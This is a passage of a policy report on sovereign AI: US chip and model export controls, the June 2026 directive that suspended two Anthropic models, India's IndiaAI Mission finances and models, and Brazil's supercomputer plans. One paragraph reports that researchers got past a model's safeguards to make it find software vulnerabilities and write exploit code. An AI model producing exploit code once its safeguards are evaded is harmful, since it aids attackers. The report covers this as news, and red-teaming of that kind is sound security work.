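# Sovereign AI in the Global South: India, Brazil, Kenya and dependence on US and Chinese providers

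## What is sovereign AI, and what dependence is it meant to reduce?

Sovereign AI is government-backed investment in domestic computing power, AI models or data, meant to give a country more control over the AI it uses. The most capable AI comes from a few companies in the United States and China, and governments elsewhere have started to treat their reliance on these companies as a weakness. Many of these governments are in the Global South, which here means the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia and Latin America, excluding China. India has the IndiaAI Mission, Brazil has an Artificial Intelligence Plan, and Kenya has a national AI strategy.

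People use the term "sovereign AI" loosely. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) last updated in August 2026, covers only projects that are explicitly tied to national strategy and have material public funding for domestic compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), models or data. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that the older phrase "digital sovereignty" has widened to cover everything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers. They ask instead which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost. That is the better question because no state controls every capability.

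Sovereign AI is often confused with data sovereignty, which concerns whose law governs a piece of data, and cloud sovereignty, which concerns where the computers holding it are and who can access them. Data stored in one country can still be subject to another country's law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can compel an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores abroad. A country can also have both data and cloud sovereignty without having sovereign AI. A hospital might keep its records under Kenyan law, in a Nairobi building that only Kenyan staff may enter, and still rely on software built around a model that its American owner can withdraw.

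### The layers of an AI system

The first dependence is on chips. Developers train and run most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia, a US company, designs the leading ones and supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. A government can cut off a buyer by refusing an export licence.

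The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control office, sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting conditions, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than the Brazilian state can. Commerce may still grant licences, but it is too early to know how freely.

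The rule also applies to chips after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips need a licence anywhere in the world if they will serve a data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing above a set threshold, and that the requirement can apply again if the centre takes on such customers later. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a modest facility. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further. It put eighteen close allies in a favoured tier and capped imports of computing power for a middle tier that included India, Brazil and Kenya. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before its main obligations began, and formally repealed it in the November 2026 rule.

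The layer above the chips consists of the data centres that house them and the cloud companies that rent them out, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle from the United States and Alibaba and Huawei from China. These companies can cut off a customer simply by suspending its account. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to the Delhi High Court.

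A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, and the most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models. The leading US developers mostly sell access through an API. The customer sends requests over the internet to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut off access at any time. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify them. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, though the developer can stop publishing newer models. CNAS found that most countries with model projects start with an existing open-weight model, called the base model, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on additional data such as text in a national language.

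A developing country starts with more of its own data than of any other layer of AI, including public records, broadcasts and speech in languages that barely appear on the web. India is trying to pool such data through AIKosha, a state platform. Foreign platforms hold much of the rest and can close access to it. Skilled people are harder to keep, because engineers leave for better pay and more powerful computers without any foreign government ordering it. The United States may be attracting fewer of them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

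The concentration is easiest to measure in compute. By the usual estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, with most of it in the United States. CNAS takes this figure from an analysis that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025, so it is eighteen months old. It also describes where large GPU clusters are located, which is a poor guide to who may rent them. A company in Nairobi can use a cluster in Virginia, but its access can be cut off.

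### The June 2026 directive

Until the summer of 2026, the idea that the US government might switch off a commercial AI model abroad was mostly a scenario in policy papers. On 9 June Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. It put Fable, which had strong safeguards, on general sale and limited Mythos, which had fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

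Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's note to clients, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the letter more bluntly, as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The government had not published the text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive*, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent it. Anthropic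 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that evening it turned both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get elsewhere.

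Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in Lawfare that the directive was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. The law firm Mayer Brown noted that the Commerce Department had treated remote access as an export, contrary to its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, while Congress was still considering a bill to give it that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

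Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos, and some US organisations that run critical infrastructure got the model back. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable returned to users worldwide after nearly three weeks. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, as quoted by 9to5Mac, it had also agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still arranging wider access to Mythos for domestic and international partners.

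The outage was short, the previous generation of models kept working, and Washington was not targeting any developing country, so the episode should not be overstated. But Commerce gave no notice, published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually had no contractual remedy, because a provider that obeys a lawful order has not failed in the ordinary sense. A milder form of the problem is delayed access to new models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A country outside such a group keeps the access it already had but has to wait for the new model.

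### Other motives, and where the term came from

Governments pursue sovereign AI partly because they fear being cut off from foreign providers. They also want models that work well in local languages, which commercial developers have little incentive to support when the speakers are few or poor. Governments want to keep health, tax and defence data off foreign servers, and they hope public compute will bring investment and jobs. CNAS lists security, economy, culture and autonomy as the drivers and notes that they overlap.

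These concerns overlap, but they call for different purchases. A government worried about language can meet much of its need by collecting text and speech and fine-tuning somebody else's open-weight model, at a fraction of the cost of building its own. A government worried about sensitive data needs domestic inference, which means running trained models on machines inside the country. Protection against being cut off by foreign providers at every layer is a much more ambitious goal, and no country has achieved it.

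The term "sovereign AI" grew out of more than a decade of debate about digital sovereignty, and Nvidia did much to popularise it. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told governments that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. That May, the company told investors that its sovereign AI revenue could approach the high single-digit billions of dollars within the year, up from nothing the year before. Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in the idea, though that doesn't make the idea wrong. A state that leaves an American cloud company to build its own data centre will probably still buy Nvidia's chips. According to CNAS, such a move "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". A more modest goal than self-sufficiency is managed interdependence, which means choosing which foreign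 dependencies to accept and which to reduce.

### What Washington and Beijing offer

The US government promotes AI exports as a complete package, from hardware and data to models, cybersecurity and applications. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", and industry was invited to comment on how the programme should work in a Federal Register notice (2025). Commerce's International Trade Administration said in an announcement that it wanted the next generation of AI infrastructure worldwide to rest on American technology, standards and values. Companies had to form consortia and bid to supply the whole stack. They had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

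Commerce had renamed the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program by the time it named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), US commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu, and selected packages get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Salesforce's package, for instance, combines its cloud architecture on US infrastructure with AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with single deals that do not include the full stack.

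On the same Monday, the US Commerce Department filed the rule that put Brazil under a chip licence requirement. Whether or not the timing was planned, a promise of faster licence reviews is worth more to a buyer who now needs a licence. The package gives a developing country access to good AI, and perhaps a way to pay for it, by making the country more reliant on the government that issued the June directive.

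China's offer is cheaper and less restrictive. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish capable open-weight models that a ministry can download and run without permission. These models trail the American frontier, at least in cyberattacks, the area that worried Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on a simulated corporate network. It completed the intrusion in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Running Kimi K3 also costs money, because its 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, more than the combined GPU memory of two standard servers with eight H100s apiece.

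Several commentators expected the June directive to push customers towards China. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* made that argument, and an opinion piece from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, held that the US government had helped create the appeal of models that no country can suddenly ban. State projects had not shifted towards Chinese models by June 2026. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose a base model, 14 used Llama, from the US company Meta, and Alibaba's models were used less often than Mistral's or Google's. Most of those choices predate the directive, so they don't show whether it will push customers towards China.

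Huawei gives buyers a second source of hardware. It sells its Ascend AI chips alongside the telecoms networks, data centres and cloud services it already supplies across Africa and Latin America. But in May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaching US export controls, because it said Huawei had probably had them made with American technology. China also has export controls, and its government could stop Chinese firms from publishing their next models.

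## What has India's IndiaAI Mission built, and how is it paid for?

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion, or roughly $1.2 billion) over five years. IndiaAI, a division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs the programme. The budget covers the programme's seven parts and a small sum for overheads. MeitY gave parliament the breakdown in a written reply, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

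| Part | What it pays for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | GPU time for approved users | 4,563 | 44% |
| Foundation models | Indian large and small models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Startup financing | Support for AI companies | 1,943 | 19% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 883 | 9% |
| Application development | AI for health, farming and government | 689 | 7% |
| AIKosh | A shared platform for datasets and models | 200 | 2% |
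| Safe and Trusted AI | Research on bias, privacy and auditing | 20 | 0.2% |
| Overheads | Administration | 103 | 1% |

Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government made the wrong choice about what to buy first.

Sahdev, a physicist, argues that computing power gets cheaper every year whether or not India subsidises it, and that India's real advantage is its 22 officially scheduled languages and hundreds of others. He is right about the long-run price, but developers who want to train a model now can't wait for it to fall. The case for the compute budget therefore depends on how much of the capacity Indian developers use.

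### How the GPU scheme works

Cloud companies, rather than the state, buy most of the GPUs and house them in their own data centres. IndiaAI selects these companies by inviting bids for an hourly price on each type of chip, and takes the lowest bid as the benchmark. Startups, universities and government bodies apply for GPU time through a portal, and the state pays part of the bill, usually 40 per cent, for those it approves.

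Ministers often quote a price of ₹65 per GPU-hour, which is an average across many chips. An H100, the Nvidia chip that developers commonly use to train large models, costs the user ₹92, according to a July 2025 reply to parliament reported in The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. Both prices roughly match a 40 per cent subsidy. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) put the average lowest bid at about ₹115, or ₹69 after the subsidy. The website veda.ng, which has compiled the Mission's parliamentary and tender records, lists an on-demand bid of ₹153 for an H100, or ₹92 after the subsidy.

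The Indian suppliers mostly provide American chips. More than three-quarters of the first 18,693 GPUs were Nvidia H100s or H200s. Das (2025), in *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms*, reported that one supplier, Yotta Data Services, accounted for nearly half of the GPUs in the first two rounds (nearly 17,000 of 34,333).

### Onboarded, installed and in use

By March 2026 the government had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, almost four times its original target of 10,000. "Onboarded" means that IndiaAI has accepted a provider's offer to supply the GPUs, which may not be running yet. But the Press Information Bureau's factsheet *Transforming India with AI* (2025) uses both "deployed" and "onboarded" for the same 38,000 GPUs.

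By mid-2025, providers had installed about 17,300 GPUs, half the number the government had approved, according to Outlook Business (*Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*). Two of the first ten providers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not installed any, though their deadline was still weeks away.

Usage was lower still. In early 2026 the Economic Times reported on a letter from IndiaAI to its providers. According to veda.ng's figures from the letter, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22 per cent of those committed. The ministry has not published the letter, but TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also put usage at a fifth, and attributed the low usage to slow installation, slow approvals and users' lack of money.

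An official figure from August 2026 appears to show much lower use. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the lower house of parliament that the government had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Running 38,000 GPUs all year would supply about 333 million GPU-hours. The sanctioned hours are less than 3 per cent of that, or about ten days of running all the GPUs.

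That comparison is unreliable, because 9.3 million hours is too low to cover everything the Mission has approved. Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, which is about 18 million GPU-hours on its own. The figure is also too low to match the subsidies. By October 2026 the government had committed ₹1,275 crore in compute subsidies, which over 9.3 million hours would be nearly ₹1,400 an hour, about ten times the full hourly price of an H100. Excluding the companies that build foundation models narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The minister's figure also counts hours approved, not hours used. The 22 per cent from IndiaAI's letter is a better guide, although it is from early 2026.

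India may need more GPUs than low usage suggests. Sachdeva notes in *From Proposals to Products* that 43 of the 506 foundation model proposals were for large language models needing at least 2,000 GPUs each. Together they would need at least 86,000, more than twice the number onboarded. Many developers want computing power but can't get approval for it or can't pay their share.

### What the state has spent

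The state subsidises GPU time only when people use it, so idle chips cost it little. This helps to explain why the Mission has spent so far below its budget. For 2024–25 the government first budgeted ₹551.75 crore, then cut this to ₹173 crore. IndiaAI received roughly ₹22 crore, about an eighth of the reduced amount. For 2025–26 the government cut the budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, of which IndiaAI had received about ₹379 crore by 9 February 2026. Almost two years into the five-year programme, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore in total, or 3.9 per cent of the outlay, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng. The budget for 2026–27 is ₹1,000 crore.

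The mission has committed more money than it has spent. The ₹1,275 crore in compute subsidies is 28 per cent of the compute budget. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* takes the figure from an analysis of portal approvals by the news site ThePrint. The ministry has not published spending for each of the mission's seven parts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the startup or skills money has reached recipients.

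In October 2026 the government changed the scheme to help the providers. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard. The government planned to encourage providers to sell spare capacity to customers worldwide at commercial rates. In a new round for 10,000 GPUs, it would also buy five years of GPU time in advance and pass it on to users as they applied.

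The advance purchase moves the risk of idle chips from the providers to the state, and it could be expensive. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years supply 438 million GPU-hours. If the state bought every hour at the two bid prices the official mentioned, ₹57 for an Intel Gaudi 2 and ₹168 for an AMD MI300X, it would pay between ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,400 crore. The whole compute budget is ₹4,563 crore. Sahdev's argument about falling prices is stronger against this purchase than against the original scheme, because the government would lock in today's prices for chips that will be old by 2031.

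Under the US chip rule of November 2026, an Indian provider selling abroad will have to turn away large Chinese customers or ask the US government for permission first.

### How the state chooses and pays model builders

The Mission treats companies that build foundation models more generously than other users. Expert committees judge each company's proposal, which describes its technical approach, data, team and costs. The government chose Sarvam first, in April 2025, and had selected 20 proposals by August 2026. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of input, such as text and speech, and eight are for small language models.

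Reports differ on how much of the compute bill the state pays. Outlook Business reported that model builders get a 100 per cent subsidy, instead of the usual 40 per cent. But it also reported that Sarvam's project cost ₹246.71 crore and that the subsidy was ₹98.68 crore, which is 40 per cent. The rest may come from the separate foundation-model budget, but the contract is not public. The project cost is plausible because it works out at about ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the going bid price for an H100.

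The largest reported award went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Sachdeva puts it at ₹900 crore to ₹988.6 crore and describes it as a compute subsidy. At the top of that range, BharatGen's and Sarvam's awards together would exceed the ₹1,058 crore that ThePrint counted for all model builders on the portal, so some of BharatGen's money probably pays for things other than compute or doesn't go through the portal.

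The developers keep the intellectual property, so the state gets less than full ownership in return. The government is set to take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in Sarvam through instruments that convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. That stake is worth $15 million to $30 million at the company's $1.5 billion valuation. Sarvam has also published its models' weights, which may matter more than the shares because any ministry or rival can now run the models.

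Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object that the state has spread its support too narrowly. By ThePrint's count, model builders received 83 per cent of the committed compute subsidy, while researchers, students and fellows received 0.8 per cent. Some researchers got as little as ₹18. Training a large model needs far more computing power than a doctoral project, so the shares alone don't prove favouritism. But with most of the GPUs idle, it is hard to see why researchers should get so little.

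### The models

Sarvam launched its 30-billion- and 105-billion-parameter models at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and published their weights in March. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the model's parameters are used for each piece of text, so running them takes less computation than their size suggests. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that both were trained from scratch in India. Many other national projects fine-tune someone else's model instead.

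Sarvam reports that its larger model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 98.6 on Math500, a mathematics test, and 71.7 on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming test. Sachdeva reports that it matched or beat two models of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.AI, on several measures. Sarvam's models were preferred about 90 per cent of the time in evaluations on Indian-language text.

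The general scores show that an Indian team can train a competent model on the Mission's GPUs, but not that India has caught up, because OpenAI and Z.AI had both released the comparison models as free downloads by August 2025. The Indian-language result is a better argument for the spending, since foreign developers have less reason to work on those languages, though the developer reported that result too. The model's modest size is an advantage for a government that wants to run AI on its own machines. At four bits per parameter, the 105-billion-parameter model takes up about 53 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs more than two full servers.

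BharatGen's Param2 is smaller, with 17 billion parameters, and supports 22 Indian languages. The consortium plans to work up to a trillion parameters. PIB describes BharatGen's AI as "homegrown" and built on domestic datasets, which is a looser claim than saying it was trained from scratch. Among the other builders, Gnani.ai has released speech models and Avataar a video generator. The Mission released two more models in early November 2026 (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026), and the government launched another family, from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, on 26 November (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

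Evidence that people use these models is thin. Sachdeva found little evidence of large-scale adoption in early 2026, when the first models were only weeks old. Sarvam is working with the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, to make Aadhaar services easier to use. The government also says public bodies use 20 AI tools, but these came out of its hackathons and innovation challenges, not the foundation-model programme.

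### Sarvam and the Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets customers use several AI models through one API. The catalogue includes Sarvam's own model and open-weight models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, described the anger this caused. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned that same week that relying on foreign models could make India a digital colony.

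The government denied that Sarvam had misused the Mission's support. It said the support was for developing Indian models and was unrelated to Sarvam's commercial services. Sarvam said the service runs on GPUs it bought with private investment, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

If Sarvam's account of the GPUs is right, the complaint about public money fails. Token Factory also gives India some control because it runs on computers in India, so no foreign company can switch off the models it already hosts, and customers needn't send their data abroad. India would still depend on Chinese developers for newer versions. The more uncomfortable point for the Mission is that its best-known model builder expects Indian customers to want Chinese models as well as its own.

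### AIKosh

The Mission's data platform, AIKosh (also spelled AIKosha), hosts datasets from government and private sources. It grew from about 3,000 datasets in July 2025 to more than 5,500 that December and 7,541 by February 2026. By December it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, according to PIB, an average of fewer than five downloads per dataset.

The number of datasets is a poor guide to how useful they are for training. Sachdeva notes that clean, properly sourced text and speech in Indian languages remain scarce. There is also little public evidence of what developers have built with the platform. The news site MediaNama pointed out that the ministry has not published an adequate procedure for removing personal identifiers from public datasets before it offers them for AI training.

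### The supercomputer from Abu Dhabi

India has also agreed to host a foreign-funded supercomputer. In February 2026 G42, a state-owned technology group from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to set up the 8-exaflop machine with the US chip company Cerebras and an Emirati university. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, the machine would match roughly 8,000 H100 chips. The Indian and Emirati governments formalised the deal in May, during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi.

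According to *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), Emirati capital pays for the machine, Cerebras supplies American chips, and India's governance framework applies, including a requirement to store the data in India. Joshi sees the deal as an example of how a country can gain capacity without relying wholly on Washington or Beijing. India controls the data and avoids the cost of the hardware, but American export law still covers the chips, and India must now also maintain good relations with an Emirati partner.

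By August 2026 the government had ordered its own system of about 1.1 exaflops for a state data centre in Delhi. It has about an eighth of the capacity of the Emirati-funded system, but it gives the government direct control of some hardware.

Indian-made AI chips are much further off. In November 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government was still finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU, according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. The chip factory that Tata Electronics is building in Gujarat will cost ₹91,526 crore, almost nine times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that the factory will make chips at 28 to 110 nanometres, several generations behind the 5-nanometre class that advanced AI chips need.

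## How far have Brazil and Kenya got with their plans?

India mostly subsidises time on GPUs that private companies own. Brazil's government wants its own large machines for universities, public bodies and companies to share, but by December 2026 it had not signed a contract for the main one. Kenya is at an earlier stage, with a strategy and a roadmap.

### Brazil's R$23 billion

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government launched the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan in July 2024, with headline funding of R$23.03 billion (about $4.4 billion) for 2024–2028. *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, a presentation by Valadares, a director at the science ministry, breaks this figure down by source.

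| Source | R$ billion | Share | Type of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 12.72 | 55% | Loans from public lenders, such as the development bank BNDES |
| Research fund | 5.57 | 24% | Grants from the national science fund, FNDCT |
| Federal budget | 2.90 | 13% | A projection that the government must confirm each year |
| Private sector | 1.06 | 5% | Companies' own investment and matching funds |
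| State companies | 0.43 | 2% | Their own spending |
| Other | 0.36 | 2% | Unspecified |

More than half of Brazil's plan is credit that companies must apply for and repay, so that part depends on how much they want to borrow. The government's summary, *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), allocates R$13.79 billion to business innovation and only R$103 million to regulation and governance.

Brazil's plan allocates R$5.79 billion (about $1.1 billion) to infrastructure and development. This is the better measure of its sovereign AI programme, and it is close to the IndiaAI Mission's total budget. It includes R$3 billion for computing infrastructure, R$1.4 billion for data and software, R$873 million for research and R$500 million for renewable energy.

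Most of the remaining R$3.3 billion or so is for training and public services. The plan also lists 31 short-term projects, including a camera that estimates the weight of cattle. Another project gives developers at the state bank Caixa a subscription to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which may well be a sensible purchase but doesn't make Brazil less dependent on US providers.

Brazil's government reports progress by the number of actions, which makes spending hard to follow. According to MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025), a notice from the science ministry, 25 of the plan's 54 longer-term actions had delivered results by November 2025 and agencies had started another 15. The standard for a result is low, since one was a call for research proposals. The tally also omits total spending and counts a R$1 million pilot the same as a R$1 billion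 computer. In its evaluation, Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), a Senate committee warned that the plan's success depended on turning guidelines into measurable and transparent results.

The most solid result so far is Brazil's upgrade to Santos Dumont, a supercomputer at the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC). The laboratory finished the seven-month upgrade in July 2025, according to DCD's *Brazil’s National Scientific Computing lab completes upgrade of Santos Dumont supercomputer* (2025).

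### From one supercomputer to two

In its 2024 plan, Brazil's government promised a supercomputer among the five most powerful in the world and set aside R$1.8 billion for it, all from research-fund grants. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported on 12 August that the government now wanted two machines instead, one American and one Chinese.

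Lula announced the package eight days later, at R$2.3 billion. Ayres reported for Reuters that R$1.3 billion would go to a system in Rio de Janeiro, developed with Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition. Brazil's research network, RNP, will run the project. According to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026), the project is meant to expand national computing capacity and develop Portuguese-language models. The cooperation agreement is due to start in July 2027.

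The other R$1 billion or so is for a supercomputer that the government will buy through a tender. Officials told Reuters that they expected Nvidia to win. The supercomputer will be housed in a university technology park in Macaíba, near Natal in Rio Grande do Norte (Vilela, 2026, *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*).

This machine is now meant to rank among the world's ten most powerful. The Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026) reported an expected capacity of 7.2 exaflops, slightly less than that of the machine G42 has agreed to build in India. A top-ten place is plausible among public research computers, but several AI companies have private clusters many times larger.

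The site may not have enough power for the advertised speed. FACC, the foundation buying the machine for LNCC, limits it to 3 megawatts, including storage and networking, in its technical specification, *Termo de Referência* (2026). At 16-bit precision, reaching the advertised speed would take about 7,200 H100 chips, which alone could draw 5 megawatts. Either the supplier would need much more efficient chips, or the government is counting calculations at a lower precision, which gives a higher figure for the same hardware.

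### Two suppliers instead of one

"The strategy is not to depend on a single company, technology or country," the government said when it announced the package. With two systems, Brazil would keep some computing power if Washington or Beijing cut off one of them. Few developing countries have tried to diversify their suppliers on this scale.

The second system would be an imperfect backup, though. Developers usually write AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes work. The US Commerce Department has had Huawei and iFlytek on its trade blacklist since 2019, so the Rio system will presumably use Huawei's Ascend chips. Commerce's 2025 warning about those chips would then apply to the system meant to protect Brazil from American pressure.

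The US government has more direct control over the Macaíba machine. If the Brazilian state chooses Nvidia's chips, it will probably need American permission under the November 2026 chip rule to receive the computer, which it is buying to depend less on foreign infrastructure. Signing earlier would not have helped, because the chips would still have shipped after the rule took effect.

The specification gives Brazil some protection. The supplier must grant a perpetual, irrevocable licence for the essential software, so it could not lawfully switch the machine off by ending a subscription. Bidders also earn points for handing over the designs of at least two earlier generations of servers, which would help Brazilian engineers fit other manufacturers' chips later. Neither provision would secure spare parts or the next generation of chips if exports stopped.

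Serpro, the state company that runs the federal government's tax systems, has separately been negotiating over Huawei chips. It already resells American cloud services to public bodies, so Chinese hardware in its own data centres would give it a second option for sensitive work. The talks are still a long way from producing working hardware, and Serpro's engineers would face the same software problem.

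### The suspended tender

FACC first planned to open bids for the Macaíba machine on 8 October 2026, then moved the date to 4 November. On 29 October it cancelled that session and ordered another revision of the tender documents. Queiroz (2026), in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027*, reported that FACC had set no new date. Once FACC republishes the tender, bidders get another 35 working days, so it is very unlikely to choose a supplier before 2027.

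The government's original scoring for the supercomputer purchase gave 70 per cent of the marks to technical quality and 30 per cent to price. *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the revised rules keep the 70 per cent for technical quality, but give 20 per cent to production in Brazil and leave 10 per cent for price. Parts of the old formula stayed in the documents, however, and the new text did not explain clearly how to score proof of local production.

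Local production may also do little for sovereignty. A company earns those marks by carrying out certain manufacturing steps in Brazil, and Queiroz points out that foreign firms could still design and control the AI chips. Brazil may therefore pay more for a computer assembled at home without gaining any control over its chips, which a foreign government can withhold.

Another gap is that the sovereignty project's first computing power could come from abroad. Before the machine is ready, the supplier must offer at least 5 per cent of the promised capacity within 180 days. It may do so remotely, from a cloud service or a manufacturer's own site, and the documents do not clearly require that site to be in Brazil.

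The government had wanted the machine running by the end of 2027. Even if FACC had republished the tender in early December 2026, bidding would have lasted until late January. The scoring rules favour delivery within 360 days, which would mean early 2028, but the specification allows up to 520 days. Queiroz thinks delivery could slip to 2028 or even 2029.

The funding is more secure than the timetable. A R$960 million agreement with Finep, the federal innovation agency, covers the estimated price of R$959 million and runs until August 2030. The supplier would receive a third on signing (against a financial guarantee), a third when LNCC accepts the machine and a third a year later. If the supplier signed in early 2027 and took the full 520 days, the last payment would fall in the second half of 2029, leaving roughly a year for further delays.

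### What the election changed

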